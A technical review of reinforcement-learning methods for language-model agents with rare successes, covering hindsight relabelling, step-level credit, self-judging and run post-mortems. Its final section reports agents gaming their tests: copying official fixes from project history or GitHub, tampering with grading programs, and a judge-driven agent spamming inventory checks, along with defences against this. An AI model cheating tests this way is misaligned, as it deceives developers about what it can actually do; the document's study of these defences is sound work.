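At a success rate of 0.5%, an agent fails 199 times for every success. A method that could learn from those failures would have far more data than one that learns only from successes. The reward from an expected failure carries almost no information, so the method has to learn from something else, such as the states the agent passed through, the error messages it received or a model's evaluation of its steps.

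### Treating a failure as a success at something else

Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a failed episode as a success at whatever it achieved. Suppose an agent has to set ten switches, one after another, to match a pattern it sees at the start, and earns a reward only if all ten match. Random choices succeed about once in 1,024 episodes. But every episode leaves the switches in some pattern, so the method stores a second copy of the episode with that pattern as the goal and a reward of 1. Every episode therefore supplies a success.

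These altered copies help with the original goals because the policy takes the goal as an input. For example, an agent that sets switches can learn from patterns it produced by accident that a switch should go up whenever the goal shows it up. The training algorithm must accept off-policy data, because the agent chose its actions while pursuing a different goal. The accidental goals also need to resemble the wanted ones. If an agent never leaves its first room, the copies only give it examples of staying in that room.

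Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, adapted the idea to language models that follow instructions with several constraints. For example, a prompt might ask for a product description that is in capital letters, is under 50 words and mentions the price. If the model's answer meets the first two constraints but omits the price, it scores 0. Their method, HiR, removes the price request from the prompt and gives the same answer a reward of 1 for the reduced prompt. Training also keeps the original failure, so comparing the two prompts shows which constraint the answer missed.

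The model writes six answers to each prompt, and HiR relabels two of the failures. Early in training, HiR favours answers the model was uncertain about, then shifts towards those that met most of the constraints. The table shows how often each model met every constraint in a prompt, averaged over the seven instruction-following tests that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
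|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Pass/fail reward | 50.7% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Partial credit for each constraint met | 51.4% | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Relabelling, with failures chosen at random | 53.2% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| HiR | 55.0% | 61.9% | 69.0% |

Partial credit improved on pass/fail reward by less than a point, while relabelling random failures improved on it by two to three. Choosing the failures carefully added another one or two. Zhang and colleagues think partial credit helped little because it gives the same score to answers that need different corrections, such as one that omits the price and one that ignores the capitals.

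They name agents as future work, but extending the method to agents is a large step. Their instructions divide into constraints that a program or a judge model can check individually. The failed dask repair would count as a fair success at the narrower task of stopping the crash in the reported example. But an episode that ran out of turns after reading three files succeeded only at reading them. An agent that seldom succeeds may produce many such episodes, and relabelling them would teach it to follow instructions that nobody will give.

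### A hindsight score for search agents

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZipRL*, take inspiration from Hindsight Experience Replay but never change the goal. Their search agent compresses what it has read after every turn, to save room in its context. A formula scores each summary. Keeping the important keywords counts for 40% of the score, a suitable length for 30%, complete sentences for 20% and the right level of detail for 10%. Each turn then gets

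advantage = GRPO advantage + 0.2 × (summary's score − average score in the episode)

The second term sums to zero over the turns of an episode, so it moves credit between turns. When every episode in a group fails, the first term is zero and only the second remains, which lets the agent learn to summarise before it can answer any questions. The second term's contribution is small, since a summary that scores 0.8 in an episode averaging 0.6 gets +0.04, compared with +2.65 for a lone success in a group of eight.

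After imitating 1,155 episodes from GPT-4o, an eight-billion-parameter agent gave exactly the right answer 26.4% of the time across five tests of question answering and web research. After reinforcement learning, it scored 30.3%. Of the weights tested for the second term, zero gave the worst result. In three runs of each version, the average reward late in training was 0.626 with the term and 0.603 without it. The standard deviation was 0.011 with the term and 0.042 without it, so the difference in averages could be due to chance.

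The choice of formula mattered at least as much. When Hu and colleagues removed keywords from the score, the agent's accuracy fell to 26.9%, which eliminated nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning. The formula also doesn't measure whether a document is trustworthy, and accuracy dropped by 85% to 99% when every retrieved document was adversarial.

### Comparing actions from the same state

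Episodes on the same task often pass through the same state, such as a page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats to give credit to single steps. Their method, GiGPO, has served as a baseline in several later trials. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and each episode gets its usual GRPO advantage.
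2. The program finds every state that occurs more than once, in different episodes or within one, and collects the actions the agent took there.
3. Each of these actions gets the reward that followed it, discounted for delay.
4. The program compares that figure with the average for the state and adds the difference to the episode's advantage.

In one of their examples from the simulated shop WebShop, an agent on a results page clicks the second item, goes back, then clicks the first item, which is the right one, and buys it. In another episode, it reaches the same page, moves to the next page of results and never finds the product. If each step of delay takes 5% off the reward, the click on the right item is worth 0.95, the click on the wrong one 0.86 and the move to the next page 0. Their average is 0.60, and they differ from it by +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The three actions are ranked correctly,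 but training still makes the wrong click more likely because the agent recovered from it.

The comparison takes about half a second of a six-minute training iteration and needs no extra episodes. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred. Many of the early repeats came from agents stuck in loops, so some of the comparisons used states repeated through poor behaviour.

GiGPO learns from a failed episode if another episode succeeded from the same state. If every episode in the group fails, all the discounted rewards are zero, and so are the differences between them. Progress rewards based on final outcomes failed on Prakash and Buvanesh's graphs for a similar reason. States must also match exactly, so a coding agent whose screen shows a different timestamp each time would seldom see a repeat, and GiGPO would reduce to GRPO.

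### Scoring steps after the outcome

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, go back over an episode once its outcome is known. Their method, HCAPO, builds on a principle from 2019: if learning the outcome makes an action look more probable, the action probably helped to cause it. Each step gets the value

ρ × γ^(steps remaining) × R

where R is the final reward, γ is a discount of 0.95 per step and ρ measures how much the outcome raises the action's probability. To estimate ρ, Tan and colleagues add the successful outcome to the prompt and measure how probable the model now finds each action it took. They divide this by the average for the episode and keep the result between 0.8 and 1.2. The model only has to score existing text, which took about 8% of training time.

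The table combines results from both papers, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 14.8% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| PPO, with a learned value function | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
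| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |

Both methods beat GRPO by 7 to 14 points, and the differences between them are mostly no larger than the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues took the other methods' scores from Feng and colleagues' paper rather than rerunning those methods. A version of HCAPO that shares credit between neighbouring steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with the larger model.

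Raising the weight of the step values from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1 lifted the smaller model's ALFWorld score from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%. The step values therefore help, but part of the gain may come from the discount rather than from ρ. A delay of eight steps changes a step's value as much as moving ρ across its whole permitted range. The test changed the weight of the discount and ρ together, so it cannot separate their effects.

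HCAPO improves the use of successful episodes but learns even less from failed ones than GiGPO does. It multiplies the value of each step by the final reward R, so all the steps of a failed episode have a value of zero and using hindsight doesn't distinguish them.

The smaller model's results are limited evidence about rare success, even though it started at a success rate of around 4% or 5%. At 4.1%, about 28% of groups of eight contain a success. The settings that Tan and colleagues list, which follow Feng and colleagues', also include a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid command, against a reward of 10 for success. Even a group with no successes could therefore teach the agent to write valid commands.

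### Learned step values and safe shaping

Yang and colleagues find that few methods for language models use a value function to assign credit to steps. They suggest research on this gap but don't claim that filling it will help. It is hard to tell from Feng and colleagues' results whether it would, because PPO with a learned value function scored 18 points below GRPO on ALFWorld with the smaller model but three points above it with the larger one.

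Learned step values also matter for reward shaping, which means adding rewards for progress. Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. If a coding agent earns 0.1 each time a failing test starts to pass, it can break and repair the same test until it runs out of turns, and outscore an agent that finishes the job. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of extra reward avoids this. The developer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and a step from s to s′ earns

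γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1, so rewards are not discounted. The potential is 0.1 at the start of a repair, 0.4 once the agent has found the faulty function and 0 when the episode ends. Finding the function adds 0.3 to the reward, and returning to a state with the starting potential subtracts 0.3, so a loop adds nothing. Over a whole episode, the potentials in between cancel, and the extra rewards add up to −0.1. Every policy's total falls by this same amount, so the best policy does not change.

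The same cancellation makes this shaping useless to plain GRPO, which uses only each episode's total reward. All eight episodes in a group start from the same state, so each total falls by 0.1, and subtracting the group's mean removes the change. If every episode fails, every advantage is still zero. An algorithm with a value function can benefit because it receives the +0.3 at the step that earned it and doesn't have to pass credit back from a distant success. This shaping is the safest form of extra reward, but it suits algorithms that language-model researchers seldom use.

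A developer could keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero. An episode that ended with the function located would then earn 0.3 more than one that ended with no progress, and GRPO could learn from the difference. This is ordinary partial credit and no longer has the guarantee.

### How normalisation distorts partial credit

When every episode in a group fails, dividing by the group's standard deviation inflates a small milestone reward, just as it inflates a novelty bonus. The effect disappears if another episode in the group succeeds. Suppose a milestone earns 0.1 and a full success earns 1. In a group of eight, one failed episode reaches the milestone and six others earn nothing. The table shows the results if the eighth episode also earns nothing and if it succeeds.

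| | Eighth episode earns nothing | Eighth episode succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.033 | 0.328 |
| Advantage of the milestone episode | +2.65 | −0.11 |
| Advantage of the success | – | +2.63 |
| Milestone episode, without the division | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| Success, without the division | – | +0.86 |

While success is rare, the milestone can therefore dominate training. This does no harm if reaching the milestone helps the agent reach the goal, but otherwise the agent will have thoroughly learned to reach the milestone before it sees many successes. Without the division, a milestone in an all-fail group affects the update about a tenth as strongly as a success does, as the developer presumably intended.

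Feng and colleagues warn that the division can exaggerate updates on very hard tasks. Removing it raised success rates by 2 to 9 points on WebShop and on the ALFWorld tasks that involve examining an object or handling two, but barely changed the ALFWorld average. Their agents earned no milestone rewards, so these results support the general concern but don't test the case in the table. Removing the division also shrinks the update from a lone success to a third of its size, so the learning rate may need to be higher.

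### A model as the judge of each step

Accurate feedback at every step can provably make learning much more efficient, but it needs a source. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gets it from the agent itself. After an episode, the model reads the whole record and marks each action +1 if it judges the action useful and −1 if not, which provides a signal even when the environment gives no reward.

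LLaMA3-8B's labels matched the researchers' on only 67% of 764 hand-labelled actions. The model approved the command that lists what the agent is carrying especially often, in 81% of cases. Training on these labels therefore raised that command's share of all actions from 8.5% to 24.3%.

Yao and colleagues' remedy, MISE, adds a calibration reward, which is higher when the share of actions the model approves of is close to the agent's actual score in the episode. With calibration, the share of inventory checks fell to 14.3%. The table shows how much of each task the agent completed in a text-based cooking game, in environments it had not trained on.

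| Training of LLaMA3-8B | Task completion |
|---|---|
| None | 17.2% |
| PPO with the game's rewards | 24.5% |
| PPO and the model's own marks | 25.6% |
| PPO and calibrated marks (MISE) | 28.9% |
| Random marks | 19.0% |
| Reversed marks | 0.2% |

The judge's uncalibrated marks improved PPO by about one point, and calibrating them added three more. Random marks gave worse results than no marks. With reversed marks, the agent followed them and acted nonsensically, even though the game still gave its usual rewards.

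Calibration has a weakness when success is rare. If the agent scores zero in an episode, the judge earns the full calibration reward only if it approves of at most one action in ten. If the agent always scored zero, the judge would therefore learn to reject nearly every action, including the useful ones. The cooking game avoided this by rewarding the agent for completing parts of the task. Calibration also compares only totals, so a judge can still earn the full reward if it approves of the right number of actions but chooses the wrong ones.

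### Learning from written feedback

An error message can contain much more information than a reward of zero. The failing dask test could show that the program had tried to write an empty block, which points almost directly to the fix. In standard GRPO, the agent can read such messages during an episode, but training does not use any that arrive after its last action.

*Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (Amin and Yildirim, 2026) lets the model retry a problem when its first attempt fails. Before retrying, the model reads the feedback and writes a review of what went wrong. If the retry succeeds, the training program stores the review for use on later problems and fine-tunes the model to produce the successful answer from the original prompt alone. The review receives the same reward as the retry, so the model also learns to write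 useful reviews.

Retries could help a lot when success is rare. Suppose an ordinary attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time and a retry after feedback succeeds 5% of the time. Eight ordinary attempts have a 4% chance of at least one success, while four attempts followed by four retries have a 20% chance. Amin and Yildirim's experiment provides little evidence about this case because they deliberately chose a task the model could partly do, school mathematics problems on which it began with a reward of about 0.71. With the same number of attempts, their method finished ahead of GRPO on both models tested.

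They also describe two methods from 2026 in which a model given the feedback acts as a teacher for one without it. The teacher can supply a target for every token even if every attempt fails, provided it can interpret the feedback. Feedback that reveals too much is a risk. If a test's message includes the expected output, the agent can pass by writing that output into the program, and fine-tuning on that program would teach the agent to guess answers it can no longer see.

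### Updates from groups with identical rewards

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, learn from all-fail groups without any extra feedback. Their method, RL-ZVP, makes every token in the failed answers less likely, by an amount that depends on the model's uncertainty when it wrote the token. In place of zero, the advantage is

−0.1 × (highest entropy in the answer − the token's entropy)

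If the highest entropy in an answer is 3, the most uncertain token gets no penalty and a fully certain token gets −0.3. Le and colleagues reason that uncertain tokens mark the points where the model chooses between approaches, and that it may need those options later. When every answer in a group is correct, the method reinforces the uncertain tokens most.

On six mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.9% when trained with GRPO and 55.1% with RL-ZVP. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.1% with GRPO and 33.9% with RL-ZVP. The larger model initially solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch. GRPO's accuracy fell sharply during the first 200 updates, while RL-ZVP's rose steadily. A common alternative is to discard groups with identical rewards and draw new problems until the batch is full. With this method, the larger model scored 49.6%, and training took three to five times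 as many attempts for the same number of updates.

Tests of the smaller model on three benchmarks separate the parts:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| Without updates from all-fail groups | 47.8% |
| Without updates from all-success groups | 47.3% |
| Same update for every token | 46.9% |
| Factor of 0.05 in place of 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Factor of 0.3 in place of 0.1 | 45.8% |

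Learning from failures added about two points. The gain vanished when all tokens got the same update or the scaling factor was halved, so the method depends on careful tuning. Training a model to make failed answers less likely can also wreck it if it has no successes to learn from, as happened in Prakash and Buvanesh's best-of-N training. Le and colleagues' models had successes on other problems, which kept them stable.

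For an agent, the largest penalties would fall on the tokens it writes most confidently, including correct file names and command syntax. A failed 84-turn repair contains thousands of such tokens. Le and colleagues tested only mathematics problems with a single written answer, where mistakenly penalizing good text does less harm than it would for an agent, whose commands could stop running.

### How rare success was in these trials

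None of these trials started with an agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts. The table lists the main starting scores, which are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of task.

| Method | Score before reinforcement learning | What an all-fail group contributes |
|---|---|---|
| HiR | 42% to 61% | Successes at reduced instructions |
| ZipRL | 26% | Credit for better summaries |
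| GiGPO and HCAPO | 4% to 15% | Only a penalty for invalid commands |
| MISE | 17% | The model's marks for each step |
| SRRL | About 71% | A success, if a retry works |
| RL-ZVP, larger model | Under 5% | A push away from the failed answers |

The agent trials with the lowest starting scores tested GiGPO and HCAPO, which can credit progress only when at least one attempt in the group succeeds. The methods that can learn from a group with no successes were mostly tested on models that already did well before training, or on single written answers. HiR has the strongest evidence that models can learn from the failures themselves, since its gain held across three models and remained when the failures were chosen at random.

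As success becomes rarer, an agent is more likely to pursue the substitute signal at the expense of the real goal, because fewer real rewards remain to correct it. MISE's judge misled an agent even though it was also earning the game's own rewards. One protection is to phase out the substitute once successes appear, as the staged training on Manufactoria did when it switched from partial credit to pass/fail reward. Another is to plot the true success rate separately from the total reward, which can keep rising while the agent is only checking its inventory.

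## Reports from whole training runs

Most developer reports describe a single run in which many things changed at once, so they rarely show which change mattered. Developers also publish far more successes than failures, so a practice common in the published successes may have been just as common in unpublished failures.

### A run that stayed stable but did not learn

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a failure. Verma tried to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, using about 280 tasks from SWE-bench. The agent typed commands in a container without internet access. It received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

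The first run used plain GRPO and updated all of the model's parameters. Reward climbed for a while, then the policy collapsed, although the job kept running normally. The policy's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens, far too short to repair a program.

The model's shift to short, safe outputs more likely came from the policy changing too much in response to a few lucky episodes than from success being out of reach, which is Verma's explanation. Short outputs also earned zero, so nothing rewarded the shift directly, and only the few groups that contained a success could change the policy.

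Five further versions followed. Two of the changes involved Clip-Cov, which holds back updates on the tokens that would reduce entropy fastest, and the drift penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model.

| Version | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain GRPO with pass/fail reward | Collapsed in about 30 steps |
| 2 | Added Clip-Cov and a drift penalty | Survived, with entropy swinging up and down |
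| 3 | Strengthened both and changed the learning rate | Entropy held steady but reward declined |
| 4 | Averaged the update differently over tokens and added partial rewards | First stable reward, but early overfitting |
| 5 | Used 280 to 300 tasks and a constant learning rate | Collapsed again at steps 18 to 22 |
| 6 | Lowered the learning rate over time, strengthened Clip-Cov and limited episodes to ten turns | Stable to step 146, without learning |

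Verma recommends changing one thing per version so that each result has one explanation, but several of these versions changed more than one. The sixth changed at least four settings. The combination was stable, but we can't tell from this run which of the changes made it stable.

By step 146, the average reward was about 0.18, slightly below its level at step 16. The highest reward was about 0.37, on the same tasks as before, and only about 5% of episodes passed any test. If no episode earned more than 0.37, those 5% contributed at most 0.02 to the average, so about nine tenths of the reward came from episodes that passed no test.

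That reward came from the partial credit, which depended on the length of the agent's output, the commands it ran and the changes it made to files. Partial credit fixed the problem of every episode in a group scoring zero, but it rewarded activity, which the agent could increase without getting any closer to a repair.

Among the causes of the failure, Verma ranks the sparse reward just ahead of the misdirected partial credit and the model's limited size. The small set of tasks and the lack of credit for individual turns rank lower. No further run tested this ranking.

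Other results suggest that model size was not the main obstacle in the failed run. Hou and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model improved through reinforcement learning on 3,200 software tasks. Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter agent solved 36.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified after ordinary GRPO training. Both models had different starting points and tools from Verma's, so these results don't refute Verma's diagnosis, which is limited to the model, reward and tasks in that run.

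### Learning from a stronger model's probabilities

Verma's proposed way out was on-policy distillation, which needs no successful episodes. The model being trained, called the student, attempts the task. A stronger model, the teacher, then gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

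Σ student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The sum is 1.15. If the student moves to 50% each, it falls to 0.22, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. The student therefore gets a correction at every token it writes, even in an episode that fails.

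The method requires both models to split text into the same tokens and receive the conversation in the same format. Training has to skip text that the environment produced, such as error messages, because neither model wrote it. The student must already be able to write valid commands. Verma also advises choosing tasks that the teacher can solve and the student can't yet, since a teacher that fails can't provide reliable guidance.

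Running the teacher takes a lot of computation, and in Verma's setup it occupied four of the eight GPUs. Compressing the teacher saves memory but changes its probabilities, which are the only training signal, so Verma recommends comparing the compressed and full versions on a sample before training.

Verma reports no results from using the method on the software agent. For that agent, the plan was to begin with single commands and interactive command-line tasks and to train mainly on an easier set of code repairs. Verma did test the method on school mathematics, where the student was already nearly as good as the teacher. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, which could be chance, but the test showed that the training code worked.

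### Thirty mathematics problems

The fall in pass@64 that Verma reports comes from a separate experiment, which compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points. Verma concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve but doesn't teach it to solve new ones, and so cancelled a longer run.

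The test had only 30 problems, and the fall in pass@64 is a change from 20 solved problems to 19, which is no real evidence of a loss. The ten problems that the starting model never solved stayed unsolved. That is slightly more informative, but it doesn't rule out that training could make as many as about a quarter of such problems solvable. Verma acknowledges that the sample is small and that a longer, more varied training recipe might give a different answer.

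The same run caused a larger loss on AIME competition problems, where the model's score with extended reasoning switched on fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. Another run, which trained only a small set of added parameters, scored 46.7%. The two runs also used different numerical precision, so the number of trained parameters may not explain the whole difference. A developer who monitors only the training task could miss a loss this large.

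### Collapse into repetition

What happened in Verma's first run can also happen, less severely, to agents that succeed more often. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 500 million parameters on three small games: choosing between two gambling machines, pushing boxes in Sokoban and crossing a slippery frozen lake. They also trained a three-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated shop. Each update used 16 attempts at each of eight starting situations.

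On the gambling task and Sokoban, the agents' performance improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training on the gambling task, an agent reasoned in varied ways about what the machines' names might mean and which machine would pay more. Later it repeated the same phrases and made the same choice each time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training had reinforced phrases that coincided with reward early on, until the agent produced little else.

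Training on WebShop did not collapse with either PPO or GRPO. The researchers attribute this to the model succeeding often from the start, though that model was also six times larger.

The most useful of several warning signs was a drop in the standard deviation of rewards among attempts from the same starting point, which happens when the attempts begin to turn out alike. On the frozen lake with PPO, this standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban the two fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. Sudden jumps in the size of the updates came later, and the agents seldom recovered after them.

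A low standard deviation is ambiguous because a group of eight successes also produces one. Falling entropy is ambiguous too, since it can mean that the agent is settling on a good method or on a useless one, and only a test of actual success can distinguish the two. Verma stopped one mathematics run because its entropy had dropped below a set floor, then resumed it and found that accuracy on held-out problems was still rising. Over the whole run, accuracy rose from 0.508 to 0.653.

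Wang and colleagues mainly countered collapse by training only on the starting situations where rewards varied most. On the frozen lake, keeping the most varied 75% delayed PPO's collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run. GRPO benefited less. The filter drops tasks the agent always fails as well as those it always solves, so it protects existing progress but doesn't help the agent reach a first success.

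### Fine-tuning before reward

For agents that begin with no successes, the most common first step is to imitate a stronger model's episodes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) measured how much this helps on TravelPlanner, a long task in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. The plan succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint, including the budget and unstated common-sense rules.

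The starting models almost never succeeded. Wu and colleagues had a stronger model attempt 5,000 practice requests and kept 1,198 successful episodes, which averaged about nine tool calls. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on these episodes, then trained each model with GRPO on 1,000 other requests and compared several rewards. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
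|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Then pass/fail reward | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Then partial credit for each constraint | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Then partial credit, changing to pass/fail | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's success rate from 0% to 6.9%. If every request had that success rate, about 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, which is enough for GRPO to learn from. The share would be lower if some requests were harder than others.

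Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, that the largest model does best with partial credit throughout, and that pass/fail reward alone is worse. The table supports this only weakly, because pass/fail reward came within about three points of the best result at every size, which is roughly the margin of error for a score near 50% on 1,000 requests. Once fine-tuning had produced some successes, the choice of reward affected scores far less than whether the model was trained with reward at all.

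Partial credit for each constraint also lowered scores outside travel planning. On seven question-answering tests, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% after fine-tuning and 36.7% after training with this credit. With a coarser version of partial credit, which counted whole categories of constraints, it averaged 42.9%.

In the same study, training on about 1,000 requests, balanced among easy, medium and hard ones, gave the best combination of performance on travel planning and question answering. Random tool failures during training noticeably reduced the agents' performance.

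Reinforcement learning on easier tasks can serve the same purpose as fine-tuning. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trained agents to write weather reports with data tools. One version first practised simpler tasks that used the tools, and the other went straight to reports. After 163 steps on reports, 2.4% of the four-billion-parameter agent's tool requests failed when it had practised first, compared with 21.5% when it had not. With 27 billion parameters, both versions were reliable, with failure rates of 0.3% and 0.9%. The agents that practised first also had more training in total, which may explain part of the gain.

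### What developers do with tasks never solved

Most developers avoid all-fail groups by removing the tasks that produce them. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, started with 21,681 tasks that ran correctly and had Qwen3.6-27B attempt each one four times. The model failed all four attempts on 72.7% of the tasks and solved 13.4% every time. Training used only the tasks it solved one, two or three times, which left 2,699, or about one in eight.

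Four attempts are too few to identify hopeless tasks. An agent with a 10% success rate on a task would fail all four attempts about 66% of the time, yet 57% of its groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. The filter therefore discards most of the difficult tasks the agent could have learned from. With 16 attempts, the number Lu and colleagues used to choose their desktop tasks, the agent would succeed at least once on such a task 81% of the time. But giving 12 more attempts to each task in *LEGO-RL* that had no success would take nearly 190,000 episodes.

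Even after filtering, about 43% of groups had identical rewards during training with one of the coding tools that *LEGO-RL* tested.

Other developers use different rules:

| Work | Rule for choosing tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *ProgAgent* (2026) | Keep a task if a strong model solves it at least once in eight attempts but less than 80% of the time, at each of four sizes of the task | Kept 215 of 250 |
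| RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) | Redesign each task until the starting model solves it a moderate share of the time | Used about 1,200 of several thousand |
| *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Adjust the difficulty during training, and rest an environment after five steps without a success | Aims for about 50% success |

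The adjustable difficulty follows a simple formula:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (success rate − 0.5)

*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with β set to 2, in which the next tasks are one level easier if all eight attempts fail and one level harder if all succeed. This keeps hard environments in use, but it requires tasks that a program can make easier or harder, and a bug in existing software can't be adjusted this way.

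RadixArk, a company that sells training infrastructure, instead changed the tasks by hand, aiming for moderate difficulty. Each task chained several problems together and allowed up to an hour and a half of work, with more than 100 tool calls. After 18 days of training on 144 GPUs, the model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard set of command-line tasks, had risen from 5.6% to 12.0%. The report includes no comparison run on unadjusted tasks, so it's unclear how much the redesign contributed.

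The largest run in these reports is by Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company collected more than 100 million episodes over four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, and performance was still rising at the end. Reflection discarded any command-line task that a strong model failed in every one of a fixed number of attempts. It acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible and treats the rule as a practical compromise.

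Screening with a strong model shows that a task can be solved, but not that the agent in training will solve it. Reflection therefore also examined groups of attempts that had all failed during training. Automated judges checked for unclear instructions, broken environments and faulty grading before accepting that a task was hard. This check matters for any agent with a low success rate, because exploration cannot help when the tests reject correct solutions.

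A task that an agent never solves at first can also become solvable later. Zhao and colleagues had a three-billion-parameter model attempt 128 household tasks in ALFWorld 64 times each, and it never solved 40 of them. After they trained it on other tasks with plain GRPO, it solved 27 of the 40 at least once in four attempts. When they instead used their own method, which gives extra guidance during training, it solved 36. A developer who had permanently removed such tasks after the first test would not have had them when they became useful, so it makes sense to retest discarded tasks as the agent improves.

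### Successes that came from a flaw in the test

Sometimes an agent's first successes are false. If an agent fixes a bug in 0.5% of its episodes and passes the tests by cheating in another 2%, four out of five of its successes teach it to cheat. For an agent that fixes the bug in half of its episodes, the same 2% would make up fewer than one success in 25.

Software tasks are especially open to this because developers usually build them from bugs that have already been fixed. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that found these fixes early in training. Some copied the later fix from the project's version history, and others copied working code from a folder left over from building the program. In one test on Django, a web framework, an agent displayed the official fix with a single command and applied it to the right function. The developers responded by removing the later history and the leftover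 copies, and restoring the test files before grading.

An audit in *Avalon-M1* (2026) found such leaks in several widely used collections of tasks:

- In SWE-smith, the bug was an unsaved change to a correct program, so one command undid it.
- SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included the project's full history, with the official fix in it.
- In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from the MiMo collection, the finished code was still on the project's main branch.
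- One test program read its result from a file that the agent could write itself.

Removing the history was not enough, as agents still downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of the 66 OpenSWE sessions examined in a later audit. *One to More, More to One* (2026) reports that agents in unrestricted trial episodes also connected to the original project and searched public sites for the fix. The developers caught this by reading the commands the agents had run, since the final code looked like any other successful repair.

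Several developers now grade the agent's work in a separate environment. They copy only the changed source code into a clean version of the project and add the hidden tests after the agent has finished, so the agent gains nothing by altering the tests or planting a result file. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) adds a safeguard before reinforcement learning begins, by training the model on examples built from its earlier cheating. In further checks, the developers still found many ways to reach a leaked solution that they had not seen during training.

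Reflection's report describes a more active search for flaws. An agent with a list of known tricks tried to get full marks on each command-line task without solving it, and the company removed every task where the agent succeeded. Before this, each task went through two simpler checks, in which a reference solution had to pass all five runs and a script that did nothing had to fail all five. The second check can catch tasks whose test program itself applies the reference fix, a fault that *LEGO-RL* reports in about 2.5% of the tasks its developers inspected.

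Some leaks are harder to see because no single action looks like cheating. In a cricket-betting environment that *Avalon-M1* examined, the agent won 61.8% of its bets, while the market's odds implied it would win 57.5%. The model probably remembered some of the results from its pretraining data. Cleaning the environment can't remove that knowledge, so a fair test would need matches played after the model's training data ends.

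Developers can also compare the pass rate of suspicious episodes with the overall pass rate. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) did this after closing known loopholes in a set of software tasks. Episodes in which the agent tampered with the grading program passed 41.5% of the time, about 18.5 points below the overall rate. Tampering was apparently no longer an easy way to earn reward, but agents may tamper more on tasks they can't solve, which would lower the pass rate even if tampering occasionally worked. When an agent has only a few successes, reading each successful episode in full is more reliable and takes little time.
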